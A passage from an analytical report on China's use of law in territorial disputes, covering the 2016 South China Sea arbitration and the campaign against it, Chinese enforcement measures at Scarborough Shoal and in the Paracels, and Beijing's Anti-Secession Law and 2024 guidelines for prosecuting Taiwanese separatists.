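On the substance, the tribunal held that UNCLOS's zones cover the whole sea and leave no room for older claims to fish or oil in another state's economic zone. Any such rights that China had held lapsed when it joined the convention in 1996. The tribunal also doubted that China had ever held any. A state acquires a historic right only if it does something that other states could object to and they tolerate it. Fishing on the high seas does not qualify, because any state may do it. The arbitrators also found no evidence that China had ever controlled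 other countries' fishing beyond its territorial sea.

In 2016 the arbitrators used the 1958 declaration from the casebook's Kinmen example as part of their evidence against Beijing. They quoted Beijing's description of its islands as separated from the mainland "by the high seas".

The outcome of several postponed claims depended on Itu Aba, the largest of the Spratlys, where Taiwan keeps a garrison. The island has drinkable water and some vegetation, and people have stayed there for long periods. The tribunal went through naval surveys, Japanese newspapers and a French account from 1933, which describes a deserted island with a potato field and a small altar. It decided that "human habitation" requires a stable community for whom the place is home:

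- The fishermen came from Hainan and went back there, apparently without ever bringing their families.
- Japanese companies shipped in labourers to mine guano in the 1920s and to catch fish and turtles in the 1930s, and the labourers left when the work stopped.
- Today's soldiers and officials live on supplies from outside and are there to support a claim to sovereignty.

Itu Aba therefore counts as a rock, as does every smaller Spratly feature that stays above water at high tide, and none of them has an economic zone. Nothing overlapped with the Philippine zone around Mischief Reef, so the tribunal had no boundary to draw and the 2006 declaration did not prevent it from ruling. If other tribunals adopted this strict standard, Japan would probably lose the economic zone it claims around Okinotorishima, a pair of tiny rocks in the Pacific.

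The arbitrators then found unanimously that China had broken UNCLOS in several ways. It had built an artificial island on Mischief Reef without Philippine permission, caused severe and irreparable harm to coral at seven reefs, tolerated the harvesting of endangered species, and kept Filipinos from their traditional fishing at Scarborough Shoal.

The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Philippine marines and Chinese vessels at Second Thomas Shoal because China had also opted out of disputes over military activities. The same exception might have covered the island-building, but Chinese officials had said publicly that the construction was mainly for civilian purposes, and the tribunal accepted this. A message intended to calm foreign opinion had therefore deprived China of a legal defence, although PLA textbooks recommend coordinating public messaging with legal warfare.

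### The campaign against the award

According to Hoffmann and Herczegh (2026) in *China and International Law*, China rejected the tribunal's decision on jurisdiction as null and void in 2015 and later rejected the final award on the same grounds. The day after the award, a Chinese vice foreign minister called it "nothing more than a piece of waste paper". Critics in China also accused Yanai of bias. Japan has its own island dispute with China, but Yanai never sat on the panel.

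In 2018 the Chinese Society of International Law published a much longer reply, a critique of more than 500 pages that filled an issue of the *Chinese Journal of International Law*. It disputes both the tribunal's jurisdiction and its findings. One of its main arguments, which develops a point from the position paper, is that UNCLOS did not replace general international law on distant island groups, and that general international law lets a mainland state treat such a group as one unit. If that were right, the size of Itu Aba would matter much less.

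Hoffmann and Herczegh judge that the effort has not persuaded lawyers outside China, and they name the German scholar Stefan Talmon as the only prominent foreigner on Beijing's side. They probably understate the doubts about the award, since their footnotes cite a critique by Chris Whomersley, a former legal adviser at the British Foreign Office.

Beijing has also penalized individuals. In 2019 Hong Kong refused entry to Albert del Rosario, the former foreign secretary closely tied to the arbitration, after he filed a complaint against Chinese officials at the International Criminal Court (Collinson 2026). In July 2025 China sanctioned Francis Tolentino, the main author of a law on Philippine maritime zones. In February 2026 it barred 16 officials of Kalayaan, the municipality through which Manila administers its part of the Spratlys. These measures do not quite fit the PLA's concept of legal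 deterrence, because they were travel bans rather than legal charges and mostly came after the people targeted had used the law themselves.

China attacked the award again around its tenth anniversary. In June 2026 the Chinese embassy in Manila called the case "a political manipulation disguised in legal garb", according to Liu (2026) in *Philippine side hypes up South China Sea arbitration again*, published by the state-run Global Times. On the anniversary, the ambassador called the award "thoroughly illegal", according to Alyssa Chen (2026) in *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*.

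### Counting governments

In the first half of 2016 Chinese diplomats asked other governments to endorse Beijing's position, and on the eve of the award the Foreign Ministry claimed more than 60 supporters. It published no full list. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI 2016), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, checked the claim against official public statements and found that 31 governments had publicly backed China. Another four denied backing it, and 26 had kept silent or been vaguer than China indicated. A further 40 governments had said the award would be binding.

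Even the count of 31 was generous, because AMTI included any government that had defended the right of states to choose how they settle disputes or to opt out of arbitration on certain subjects. The 22 members of the Arab League qualified through joint statements that mentioned this right. Few of China's supporters later rejected the award.

AMTI has kept counting since, sorting governments by what they say about compliance. The 2021 figures below come from Marquez's *34 nations back 2016 arbitral ruling*, and the 2025 figures come from AMTI's *Arbitration Support Tracker*.

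| Date of count | Called for compliance | Positive, but no call for compliance | Rejected the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| July 2021 | 8 | 34 | 8 |
| January 2025 | 27 | 17 | 8 |

The right-hand column includes Taiwan, which rejected the award because of the finding on Itu Aba, not to support Beijing. The first column grew mainly because governments in the second hardened their language. Fourteen European states did so in July 2023, and India and South Korea did so the same year. AMTI links the change to the war in Ukraine and to a more active Philippine policy. In 2016 it also noted that governments supporting the award scored much better on corruption and political freedom than those rejecting it, but the averages prove little because they cover only seven governments on one side and six on the other.

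In July 2026 fourteen governments called the award final and legally binding in the *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary* (2026), which the German Federal Foreign Office published. The Philippines was the only Southeast Asian state to sign it. Four of the fourteen (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia) seem to be new to AMTI's first column, which would bring it to about 31. The European Union also reaffirmed the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *14 nations and the EU reaffirm 2016 ruling invalidating China's claims* (2026). Most of the world's governments have never taken a position on the award.

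### Planned or improvised?

Writers who see a long-planned campaign begin their accounts well before the arbitration. In 1996 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, said that the country must use international law as a weapon to defend its interests. The PLA adopted the Three Warfares in 2003. By then China had written its claims into domestic statutes, including a 1998 law on the exclusive economic zone that reserves its historic rights without defining them. Some scholars suspect that Beijing kept the nine-dash line vague so that it could decide later how much to claim.

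Hoffmann and Herczegh reviewed this record and found little evidence of a methodical campaign. China was active in the conference that drafted UNCLOS and pressed its views on several other maritime questions, but never asked the conference to accept the line. It worked out a coherent legal position only after the Philippines began the arbitration. They think China's attacks on the award look more like "a desperate attempt to salvage the damage" than like lawfare.

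For the years before 2013, they are probably right. A government preparing for a legal contest would have explained its line, or at least avoided public promises that undercut its defence. The 2006 declaration looks more like preparation, since it came seven years before the case and was aimed at this kind of suit. But France, Russia and South Korea had already filed similar declarations.

Hoffmann and Herczegh's conclusion is less convincing for what came afterwards. China lobbied dozens of governments and assembled a 500-page critique, which took organization, and they themselves write that it "mustered significant resources" to resist the award. They base their conclusion partly on whether China's legal argument was sophisticated, but the PLA's writers require only that law help the side that uses it. They also consider lawfare too vague a concept for legal analysis, which makes it hard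 to show that a particular case falls outside it.

The PLA's role remains unclear. The Foreign Ministry, ambassadors and academics argued China's case in public, and none of the accounts of the case cites a PLA order or plan. The navy exercised near the Paracel Islands in the week before the award, and days afterwards the air force publicized a bomber flight over Scarborough Shoal. Ten years later, China Military Online, the military's English-language website, ran *The Philippines' "new variant" of illegal claims* (2026), which accuses Manila of "putting on a show" for the anniversary, but its author, Ding Duo, works at a civilian institute. This is compatible with the Three Warfares, but most likely the Party's civilian agencies improvised a campaign after Manila sued, and the military joined in.

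How well the campaign worked depends on which of the PLA's own standards one applies. Officers following the 2004 casebook would judge it by results in the field, where China lost almost nothing. China kept its artificial islands, and in April 2020 it created two administrative districts to govern the Paracels and the Spratlys. The tribunal could not enforce its decision.

The campaign failed to achieve legal superiority. The number of governments calling for compliance nearly quadrupled during the campaign, and any state that objects to Chinese conduct can now cite a unanimous ruling. Bautista and Arugay, in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail*, similarly argue that although China did not comply, the award helped establish the law of the sea as the framework for the region's arguments over maritime claims.

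### Manila's legal offensive

Chinese analysts make the same accusation against the Philippines. China's Foreign Ministry had already said in 2014 that Manila's real aim was to put political pressure on China. Bao (2025), of a Chinese maritime research centre, writes in *The Philippines’ Legal Offensive and the Evolving Lawfare* that the Philippines leads a legal offensive with the support of outside powers. Nanjing University's *Rules and Disarray*, a ten-year assessment of the award, adds that the ruling has made it harder for Manila to change its policy, left less room for compromise and given outside powers a reason to increase their presence.

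Those who call the arbitration Philippine lawfare have a point if the term simply means using law in place of force. Manila chose its claims to get around China's opt-outs, and it has kept building on the award. According to PTV News' *PH deposits Bajo de Masinloc chart with UN*, it deposited the Scarborough chart under an UNCLOS rule on publicizing baselines and cites the award among its grounds for a territorial sea there. But both countries had accepted arbitration in advance as the procedure for disputes of this kind, and a weaker state has few other ways to press a stronger one. Other claimants have been more cautious. Malaysia has taken sovereignty disputes with its neighbours to international courts but prefers quiet diplomacy with China, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

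Bao expects more cases and sees three routes:

- The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which requires no consent from China. Mauritius obtained one against Britain over the Chagos Islands in 2019.
- Several claimants could create a joint body by treaty and have it seek an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A group of small island states did this on climate change and got its opinion in May 2024.
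- The Philippines could begin a second UNCLOS arbitration, which Bao thinks the likeliest.

He advises Beijing to "embrace" lawfare by building a team of law-of-the-sea specialists, planning for different legal scenarios and presenting its arguments more consistently. This is odd advice to give in late 2025 to a government that had supposedly mastered lawfare decades earlier, and it lends some support to Hoffmann and Herczegh.

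Philippine officials have talked about a second case for years. In January 2025 the justice secretary, Crispin Remulla, said a decision on where to file had to come "very soon", according to Reuters' *Philippines to pick venue soon for second South China Sea case* (2025). The case would concern coral damage and giant clam harvesting. ABS-CBN's *Carpio urges PH gov't to file twin arbitration cases against China* reported that in July 2025 Antonio Carpio, a retired Supreme Court justice, urged the government to bring two cases. One would challenge the dashed line again, this time involving the other claimants, and the other would settle who owns the Spratlys, a question no UNCLOS tribunal can decide.

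In early November 2026 Manila was apparently still preparing. Rommel Banlaoi, who heads a Philippine security-studies association, told a conference in Sanya, China, that officials were collecting evidence and drafting documents, but that nothing would happen until President Marcos approved. He said Manila wants compensation for environmental damage and economic losses, whereas in 2013 it asked only for declarations. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed his remarks from the *South China Morning Post*.

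Banlaoi named jurisdiction as one of the biggest obstacles. An environmental claim avoids questions of ownership and boundaries, and the 2016 tribunal agreed to hear one. But China has since put missiles on several of the artificial islands, so it could now far more plausibly describe the construction there as military. A claim about fishermen digging up giant clams would be harder to exclude as military.

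## Scarborough Shoal: enforcing a claim as domestic law

The 2016 tribunal could not decide who owns Scarborough Shoal, where the dispute that led to the arbitration began. China claims the shoal as Huangyan Dao, and since 2021 it has issued laws and orders that its own ships can enforce there. Its coast guard officers can cite these rules by radio to Filipino crews. China thus sets the legal terms itself, whereas in the arbitration it mostly had to answer arguments that Philippine lawyers had chosen.

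Scarborough Shoal is a roughly triangular reef that encloses a lagoon, about 120 nautical miles off Luzon. A few of its rocks stay above water at high tide, which entitles it to a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles.

### Beijing's premise

China's position follows fairly easily if the shoal is Chinese. Chinese law then applies there, and a foreigner who fishes without permission breaks it just as he would off Hainan. To support its claim, Beijing cites centuries of Chinese use and argues that treaties between Spain and the United States set the western limit of the Philippines at 118 degrees east, which leaves the shoal just outside. Manila answers that a treaty of 1900 also transferred islands beyond the earlier limits, and that American and Philippine authorities used and administered the shoal for decades. Taiwan also claims the shoal. No court can decide who owns it unless the claimants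 agree to a case.

Chinese lawyers see the Philippines as the side changing the status quo. *A Legal Critique of the Philippines’ Actions in the South China Sea*, by Xu, Zhang and Chen, describes Philippine activities at the shoal in 2024 as intrusions into China's territorial waters. President Marcos also signed a Maritime Zones Act on 8 November 2024 that wrote the tribunal's findings into Philippine law. Both governments now treat the shoal as a matter of domestic law, but only China has enough ships there to keep the other side out.

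### Weapons and detention

China's legislature passed the Coast Guard Law in January 2021. In 2018, Beijing had moved the coast guard from the State Council, China's cabinet, to the People's Armed Police, which answers to the Central Military Commission. That commission ratified the 2005 guidelines on legal warfare, so the agency that polices the shoal has a closer institutional link to the doctrine than the diplomats who fought the arbitration.

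The law allows "all necessary measures including the use of weapons", in China Justice Observer's translation, when foreigners encroach, or are about to encroach, on China's sovereignty, sovereign rights or jurisdiction at sea. MarineLink reported that the bill also let officers board foreign ships, demolish foreign structures on reefs claimed by China, and temporarily close areas of sea.

It is unclear where all this applies. Japan's Ministry of Defense, in *The Coast Guard Law of the People's Republic of China*, objects that the law covers "maritime areas under Chinese jurisdiction" without defining them. A draft included an open-ended list of these areas, but the legislature removed it before adopting the law. Like the unexplained nine-dash line, the omission allows ships to act on a broad reading while diplomats defend a narrower one.

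The Foreign Ministry said in 2021 that the law matched international practice. A comparison by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative partly supports this claim. South Korea lets its coast guard use force in cases of national security, but Vietnam does not include the defence of sovereignty among the listed cases in which its coast guard may use firearms.

The text still has two problems under the law of the sea. First, it makes encroachment on "jurisdiction" enough to justify force, which would cover an unlicensed fishing boat. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that officers must avoid force where they can and otherwise use no more than is reasonable and necessary. Second, most of the ships that confront the Chinese coast guard belong to the Philippine coast guard or fisheries bureau, and UNCLOS protects foreign government ships from arrest even in a territorial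 sea. This problem would remain even if China owned the shoal. Beijing can reply that Article 25 allows "necessary steps" against passage that is not innocent, but how far such steps may go against a government ship is disputed.

In practice the Chinese coast guard has relied on water cannon. It used them against the Philippine ship *Bagacay* near the shoal on 30 April 2024, according to *China’s Destabilizing Declaration of a National “Nature Reserve” at Scarborough Reef* (2025), a briefing by lawyers at US Indo-Pacific Command. On 11 August 2025, during another operation against Philippine vessels, a Chinese coast guard ship collided with a Chinese destroyer. After a confrontation in July 2026, the coast guard said it had used verbal warnings, blocking and water cannon "in accordance with the law and regulations", as MarineLink's *China Patrols South China Sea Shoal* (2026) reported.

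In May 2024 Beijing added an order on procedure, which took effect that June. It allows the coast guard to hold foreigners for up to 60 days without trial if they are suspected of crossing China's border illegally. Cai, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, pointed out that the power to detain already existed and that the order spelled out the procedure for the first time. Beijing published the order as a convoy of Filipino civilians and fishermen arrived near the shoal. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said nobody need worry "as long as they have not done anything illicit", according to the Daily Express (2024), a Malaysian newspaper.

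That assurance offers little to someone whose presence Beijing considers illegal. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs objected that a state cannot enforce its domestic law in another state's waters or on the high seas. China does not think it is doing so, and within 12 miles of the rocks the dispute depends on who owns them. Further out, the order conflicts with UNCLOS regardless of ownership. In an exclusive economic zone, Article 73 requires the prompt release of arrested crews on a reasonable bond and forbids imprisonment for fishing offences unless the states concerned have agreed to it. Treating fishermen as illegal border-crossers would get around that protection.

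Accounts of the shoal since June 2024 describe Chinese crews blocking Filipinos, using water cannon on them and warning them off, but not detaining any under the order. If the order has had any effect so far, it has been as what the PLA's writers call legal deterrence.

### The baselines

On 10 November 2024, two days after Marcos signed the Maritime Zones Act, Beijing published baselines around the shoal. A state measures its territorial sea from these lines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited UNCLOS and the Chinese statute on the territorial sea in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s release of the Baselines* (2024). In Voice of the South China Sea's *China’s Announcement of the Baselines of the Territorial Sea* (2024), two Chinese scholars, Ding Duo and Lei Xiaolu, called the step a necessary exercise of sovereignty.

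CSIS's *Manila and Beijing Clarify Select South China Sea Claims* describes the baselines around Scarborough Shoal as largely in line with international practice, unlike the sweeping baselines that China drew around the Paracels in 1996. China treats the shoal as part of a larger group, the Zhongsha Islands, whose other members are under water. Its lawyers' theory of island groups would have allowed it to draw one line around the whole group, but it did not. That restraint seems consistent with the 2004 casebook, since a modest claim is harder to attack.

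Water on the landward side of a baseline is internal water, so China now classes the lagoon as internal. The 2016 award upheld traditional fishing rights in the territorial sea, and CSIS warns that UNCLOS does not extend those rights to internal waters. Beijing rejects the award, but the baselines give it a reason to close the lagoon to Filipinos without disputing the award.

The coast guard promised stronger patrols almost immediately, according to USINDOPACOM's *INDOPACOM Legal Vigilance Update 9* (2024). In December, China deposited the coordinates and a chart with the United Nations, as Global Times reported. The Philippine Mission to the UN followed in January with its *Note No. 6-2025* (2025). Depositing a chart publicizes a claim but does not validate it. Manila deposited its own chart in July 2026, so the United Nations now holds rival charts of the same reef.

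### The nature reserve

The State Council approved a national nature reserve at the shoal on 10 September 2025. It covers 3,523.67 hectares, about 35 square kilometres, and comes under the city of Sansha, according to Xinhua's *China releases details of Huangyan Dao national nature reserve* (2025). Nobody may enter the core zone, about a third of the area, without advance approval. In the rest, where foreigners need permission, the regulations list research, teaching, tourism and the breeding of rare species as allowed activities, but not fishing.

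Voice of the South China Sea (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, called the reserve a "natural step" after the baselines. The phrase describes the method accurately, in that Beijing first said where its territory was and then began to regulate it.

UNCLOS requires states to protect rare and fragile ecosystems, and a reserve in a state's own waters is a normal way to do so. The Philippine National Security Council replied that China was claiming stewardship over an ecosystem it had damaged itself. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative measured about 1,900 acres of scarring from Chinese clam harvesting at Scarborough, more than at any other reef in the South China Sea. That damage may be a reason to protect the shoal, but the reserve also shuts out fishermen whose access the tribunal upheld, and China consulted none of the other claimants.

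Chinese writers have been open about the reserve having a purpose beyond conservation. Bao (2025), in *Huangyan reserve a milestone in ocean governance*, expects the reserve to protect the coral and reinforce China's "legitimate administrative presence". Wu Shicun, who leads a government-sponsored think tank in Hainan, said the aim was to limit the appearance of Philippine vessels and cut the cost of constant patrols.

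Such candor could hurt China in court. Judges deciding who owns an island normally disregard what a state did after the dispute took shape, unless the state was continuing earlier practice and was not trying to improve its legal position. The International Court of Justice applied that rule in 2002 to two islands that Indonesia and Malaysia both claimed. The dispute over Scarborough had taken shape by 2012 at the latest, so a reserve created in 2025 adds almost nothing to China's title. Wu's explanation also makes it harder for China to invoke the exception.

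The coast guard was citing the reserve within five weeks. On 13 October 2025, Philippine fisheries vessels were bringing supplies to Filipino fishermen when Chinese ships ordered them by radio to leave the "environmental reserve", saying their boats could harm the area. The coast guard could give this order without invoking the nine-dash line or historic rights.

### Two laws from May 2026

China's revised Maritime Law, in force since 1 May 2026, has little to do with Scarborough Shoal. It is a commercial shipping code, first adopted in 1992 and revised in October 2025, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Maritime Law of the People's Republic of China*, and its rules don't cover which boats the coast guard should stop. C3S, an Indian think tank, has portrayed the law as a bid for jurisdiction over international shipping. It objects to a rule that applies Chinese law to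 international cargo contracts whenever the port of loading or discharge is in China. The law firm Reed Smith says the same rule gives the parties more certainty. Traders who prefer English law may resent it, but the United States has applied its own carriage statute to cargo entering or leaving American ports since 1936.

The National People's Congress's *Fisheries Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2025)* (2025), which took effect on the same day, applies to China's territorial sea, its economic zone and "other sea areas under the jurisdiction" of the country. It leaves that last phrase as vague as the Coast Guard Law does. Article 13 requires foreigners to get approval before they fish in these waters. That rule is old, but a new chapter divides enforcement between the fishery authorities and the coast guard, according to China Daily's *Amendment adds green focus for fishing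 industry* (2025).

Article 13 also does not apply where a treaty China has joined provides otherwise. Manila could argue that UNCLOS, as the tribunal applied it, is such a treaty and that Chinese law itself therefore protects Filipino fishermen at the shoal, though Chinese courts are unlikely to agree.

Chinese activity at the shoal rose in 2026, but the timing does not suggest that the new Fisheries Law caused the increase. In February, Filipino boats resumed fishing within 12 miles of the rocks, according to WPS Dispatch's *Approaching the 10th anniversary of the Arbitral Award, China intensifies presence* (2026), a situation report that relies largely on the Philippine Coast Guard. From March, six to eight Chinese maritime militia vessels, fishing boats that work for the state, stayed inside the lagoon. On 10 or 11 April, three weeks before the law took effect, a floating barrier about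 352 metres long appeared across the lagoon's southeastern entrance. In late May, Philippine officials found a floating structure inside the lagoon, which they thought might support Chinese research.

Antonio Carpio, the retired judge who wants new arbitration cases, compared the structure to China's first huts on Mischief Reef in 1995. "If they put up a platform there, that's occupation," he said. The structure was gone by 17 June, though Chinese ships stayed, according to *South China Sea News No. 153* (2026), a digest from the Singapore law centre CIL. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) reported a confrontation between the two navies that month, as the Philippines and its allies were finishing a joint exercise.

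### A court in the Paracels

China has gone further in the Paracels, which it has controlled entirely since 1974 and which Vietnam also claims. By 2025 the Supreme People's Court had set up a branch of a maritime court on one of the islands. According to *Turning the tide* (Dutton, 2026), Chinese authorities prosecuted "10 defendants from a neighboring country", probably Vietnamese fishermen.

Prosecuting crimes committed in a disputed territory can be better evidence of sovereignty than patrolling it. In 1953 the International Court of Justice awarded the Ecrehos, a group of islets in the English Channel, to Britain rather than France, partly because courts in Jersey had long tried crimes committed there. Dutton, an American scholar of the law of the sea, concludes that the Chinese prosecution solidifies China's sovereignty over the Paracels and weakens Vietnam's claims.

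He probably overstates the legal effect. The Jersey courts had been hearing such cases since the nineteenth century, well before the dispute became acute, whereas China's trial comes decades after Hanoi and Beijing began disputing the islands. Vietnam also keeps objecting. CIL's *SCS News No.150* (2026) records that in March 2026 Vietnam protested against Chinese building at Antelope Reef, in the Paracels, and called foreign activity there without its permission "completely illegal and invalid". The risk of prosecution may still keep fishing crews away now, whatever judges might one day decide about title.

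China could in principle do the same at Scarborough. It has a detention procedure, a fisheries law and courts that claim jurisdiction. But putting Filipinos on trial would be a much graver step than using water cannon, and there is no public evidence that Beijing plans to do it.

### A window to change the rules?

Dutton thinks China's leaders see an opportunity. In June 2026 the China Institute for Marine Affairs, part of the Ministry of Natural Resources, published a report calling for "reform and improvement" of maritime law. The institute's researchers argued that a shift in global power had created room for new rules, and accused unnamed states of abusing freedom of navigation. The next month Wu told the *South China Morning Post* that China would become "even more proactive". He said Beijing might build permanent facilities at Scarborough if challenges made law enforcement there difficult.

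Xi Jinping has told officials since 2021 to use law in international competition, and Dutton considers whether ministries may only now be following that instruction. He finds it more convincing that China is acting on an opportunity, because a think tank of the Ministry of State Security wrote in May that the United States was turning away from the order it had created. He adds that another long conflict in the Middle East has worn down American ships and weapon stocks.

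Dutton's evidence is a better guide to mood than to decisions, since think tanks may be floating ideas or telling leaders what they want to hear. Wu had already made his threat in September 2025, when he said that if the reserve proved inadequate, the logical consequence would be defensive facilities on reclaimed land. The Coast Guard Law, the detention order, the baselines and the reserve all came before the events that Dutton emphasizes. Favorable conditions might explain a faster pace in 2026, but Beijing began the work when conditions were less favorable.

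Construction at Scarborough Shoal would raise a different legal question from construction at Mischief Reef. Scarborough has rocks that a state can own, and the owner may build in the territorial sea around them, subject to its environmental duties. China's case for an artificial island there would therefore depend on who has sovereignty over the rocks, which is unresolved. Building there would also break a promise in the non-binding 2002 declaration not to settle uninhabited reefs.

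Dutton doubts that China can lead a reform of maritime law. China would need rules that other countries could also use, and he thinks its claims to historic rights and its baselines elsewhere do not meet that requirement.

### Control of the water

In *Occupational Risk?*, Sato (2026) used tracking signals to count Chinese coast guard ships near the shoal in ship-days. One ship present for one day is one ship-day.

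| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days | Average ships present per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1,099 | 3.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 933 | 5.2 |

Crews can switch their signals off, so the totals are probably too low. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Coast Guard Increases Presence at Scarborough Shoal in 2026* (2026), which draws on the same research, reports that Philippine government ships also came more often in 2026 but averaged only 43 ship-days a month, compared with China's 156.

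Chinese ships now keep a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, but China's territorial sea extends only 12 nautical miles from its own baselines. Beijing also claims an economic zone there, which the tribunal rejected. Even a valid zone would let China regulate fishing but not turn back every passing ship. The outer part of the perimeter therefore has no good basis in China's own laws, let alone in UNCLOS.

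China's control is also incomplete. Filipinos still fish near the shoal, and WPS Dispatch found Chinese crews more restrained toward Philippine supply missions in February and April 2026, when allied navies were exercising nearby. The timing suggests that the allied presence may have encouraged restraint, although the barrier across the lagoon also went up in April.

By autumn China was announcing the patrols every month. On 30 October the coast guard said it had stepped up law enforcement since the start of the month and called this a "necessary countermeasure" to Philippine provocation, according to Global Times' *China Coast Guard conducts law-enforcement patrols in the territorial sea* (2026). People's Daily's *China conducts military, law-enforcement patrols around Huangyan Dao* (2026) reported that on 29 November the PLA's Southern Theater Command used nearly the same language about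 its own combat-readiness patrols, held the same day as the coast guard's. The PLA's involvement is therefore plain, although no published order describes the laws and patrols as a single campaign. "Countermeasure" is an odd word for policing, because in international law it means an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach. A government enforcing valid laws on its own territory would not need one.

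### Acceptance by other states

Few governments have accepted China's version. The United States rejected the nature reserve, and Australia's ambassador in Manila said Filipino fishermen keep their right of access. Canada's ambassador accused China of using environmental protection as a guise for occupying the shoal, according to *China's Nature Reserve at Scarborough Shoal*, a Vietnamese analysis from Nghiên cứu Biển Đông. In *Reshaping the international legal order*, a Dutch study of Chinese lawfare, Girardi, Hoefnagels and Kwak (2026) found little sign of other states adopting China's maritime rules. They rate the spread of these rules as "low" and international support for them as "very low". The ratings are the researchers' own judgment and cover maritime security generally.

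Most governments have no direct stake in who owns the rocks. CSIS expected them to stay silent about the baselines, which do not obstruct navigation, and their silence would not amount to consent. Silence from Manila would be riskier for its claim, because a claimant that stops objecting can lose its title over time. Manila has kept objecting. It answered the Chinese chart at the United Nations in January 2025, condemned the reserve that September, and lodged a diplomatic protest over the floating structure in 2026.

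## Taiwan: laws written before a crisis

PLA writers want the legal case ready before any fighting starts. China has had a statute on using force against Taiwan since 2005 but has never used force under it. All of Beijing's Taiwan legislation depends on its claim that the island is a Chinese province, although the People's Republic has never governed it.

### Three conditions for force

The National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) dates from 14 March 2005, the year in which the Central Military Commission ratified its guidelines on the three warfares. Taiwan's president at the time, Chen Shui-bian, had said that there was one country on each side of the strait. Much of the law is conciliatory. It promises trade, direct transport links and negotiations "on an equal footing". But Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means and other necessary measures" in three situations:

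- "Taiwan independence" forces bring about the fact of Taiwan's secession from China.
- Major incidents occur that would entail secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted.

The law does not define any of these conditions. A formal declaration of independence would presumably meet the first, but it is unclear whether a new constitution would. The third requires no action by anyone in Taiwan, since Beijing could decide that it had waited long enough. The State Council and the Central Military Commission decide whether to use "non-peaceful means" and promptly report to the legislature's standing committee. The term could cover a blockade or the seizure of a small island as well as an invasion.

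The phrase "shall employ" in the English text makes force sound compulsory, but the Chinese text uses *de* (得), which normally means "may" in a statute. The law therefore lets Beijing choose not to act when a condition is met, and change what counts as meeting it. In 2018 a former leader of Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang called keeping the status quo "disguised Taiwan independence", and mainland media spread her remarks widely. On that view, Taiwan could meet the first condition just by keeping the status quo.

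A domestic statute cannot give a state the right to attack another. Article 3 of the Anti-Secession Law deals with this by describing the Taiwan question as left over from China's civil war and as an internal affair. Beijing can then argue that the UN Charter's ban on force in "international relations" does not apply. But many international lawyers think the ban also protects a territory that has long governed itself behind a stable dividing line, whatever its formal status.

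### The guidelines of June 2024

For nineteen years Beijing had a law about Taiwan as a whole but no detailed rules for punishing individual Taiwanese. It published some on 21 June 2024. The Taiwan Affairs Office's *Transcript of the Press Conference on the Opinions on Punishing the Crimes* records how officials explained them. China's highest court, its chief prosecutors and three ministries had drawn up 22 articles on prosecuting "diehard" separatists. Secession was already a crime, but the guidelines list what counts as secession in Taiwan's case:

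- founding a separatist organization, planning its program or directing its members
- trying to change Taiwan's legal status through legislation or a referendum
- promoting Taiwan's entry into international organizations reserved for states, or official and military contacts abroad, in order to create a separate Taiwan
- using public office to distort the "fact" that Taiwan is part of China, or to suppress supporters of unification

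A catch-all clause follows. A Taiwanese foreign minister could hardly do the job without risking the third charge.

Active participants face three to ten years in prison, and ringleaders can be sentenced to death. Courts can try people in their absence if the Supreme People's Procuratorate approves. The time limit for prosecution does not start while the conduct continues, and no limit applies if someone evades an investigation that the police have opened. The guidelines also let prosecutors drop a case against someone who gives up separatism and helps undo the harm.

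Officials stressed that they were targeting "a very small number" of people. Threatening individuals in this way resembles the American warnings to Iraqi generals that PLA writers admired. However, none of the five bodies that issued the guidelines belongs to the PLA.

Beijing argues in its defence that states everywhere punish secession, and many do. Spain imprisoned Catalan leaders in 2019 over an independence referendum, but it governed Catalonia, and they had broken laws that Spanish courts were already applying there. China wants to punish people for what they do where another government's laws apply. ARTICLE 19's *China: New guidelines intensify attack on freedom of expression in Taiwan* objects that the offences are vague and seem to apply to foreigners too. The legal scholar Jacques deLisle makes the same point about foreigners in the CSIS podcast *Unpacking China's Anti-Secession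 Law*.

### The case against Puma Shen

China had already jailed Taiwanese people it detained inside China. In August 2024 a court gave Yang Chih-yuan, an activist living in China, nine years in prison for separatism. The publisher Li Yanhe, who had gone there on a visit, got three years in February 2025 for books he had published in Taiwan.

Puma Shen (Shen Pao-yang) was a legislator for Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party and a co-founder of Kuma Academy, which teaches civilians first aid, evacuation and other skills for an invasion or a natural disaster. Beijing sanctioned him in October 2024, and in June 2025 it barred Chinese companies from trading with his father's auto-parts firm. On 28 October 2025, police in the inland Chinese city of Chongqing announced a criminal investigation of Shen, who was in Taipei. According to Human Rights Watch's *China: Dubious Criminal Investigation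 of Taiwanese Legislator* (2025), he is the first person from Taiwan known to be investigated under the guidelines.

*Police look into possible secession acts* (Li, 2025) reports that the police notice accuses Shen of founding a separatist organization. On state television, the police also accused him of spreading "fake news" that China would invade, although a Chinese statute reserves the right to use force. The Taiwan Affairs Office called the investigation just and necessary, according to Xinhua's *Police probe into suspected 'Taiwan independence' secessionist a just move* (2025).

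Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *'Not afraid': DPP lawmaker slams China over 'secession' investigation* that Shen expected an arrest warrant next and then a sentence in his absence. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, answered that Beijing had "no jurisdiction" and was trying to "intimidate and divide" the island.

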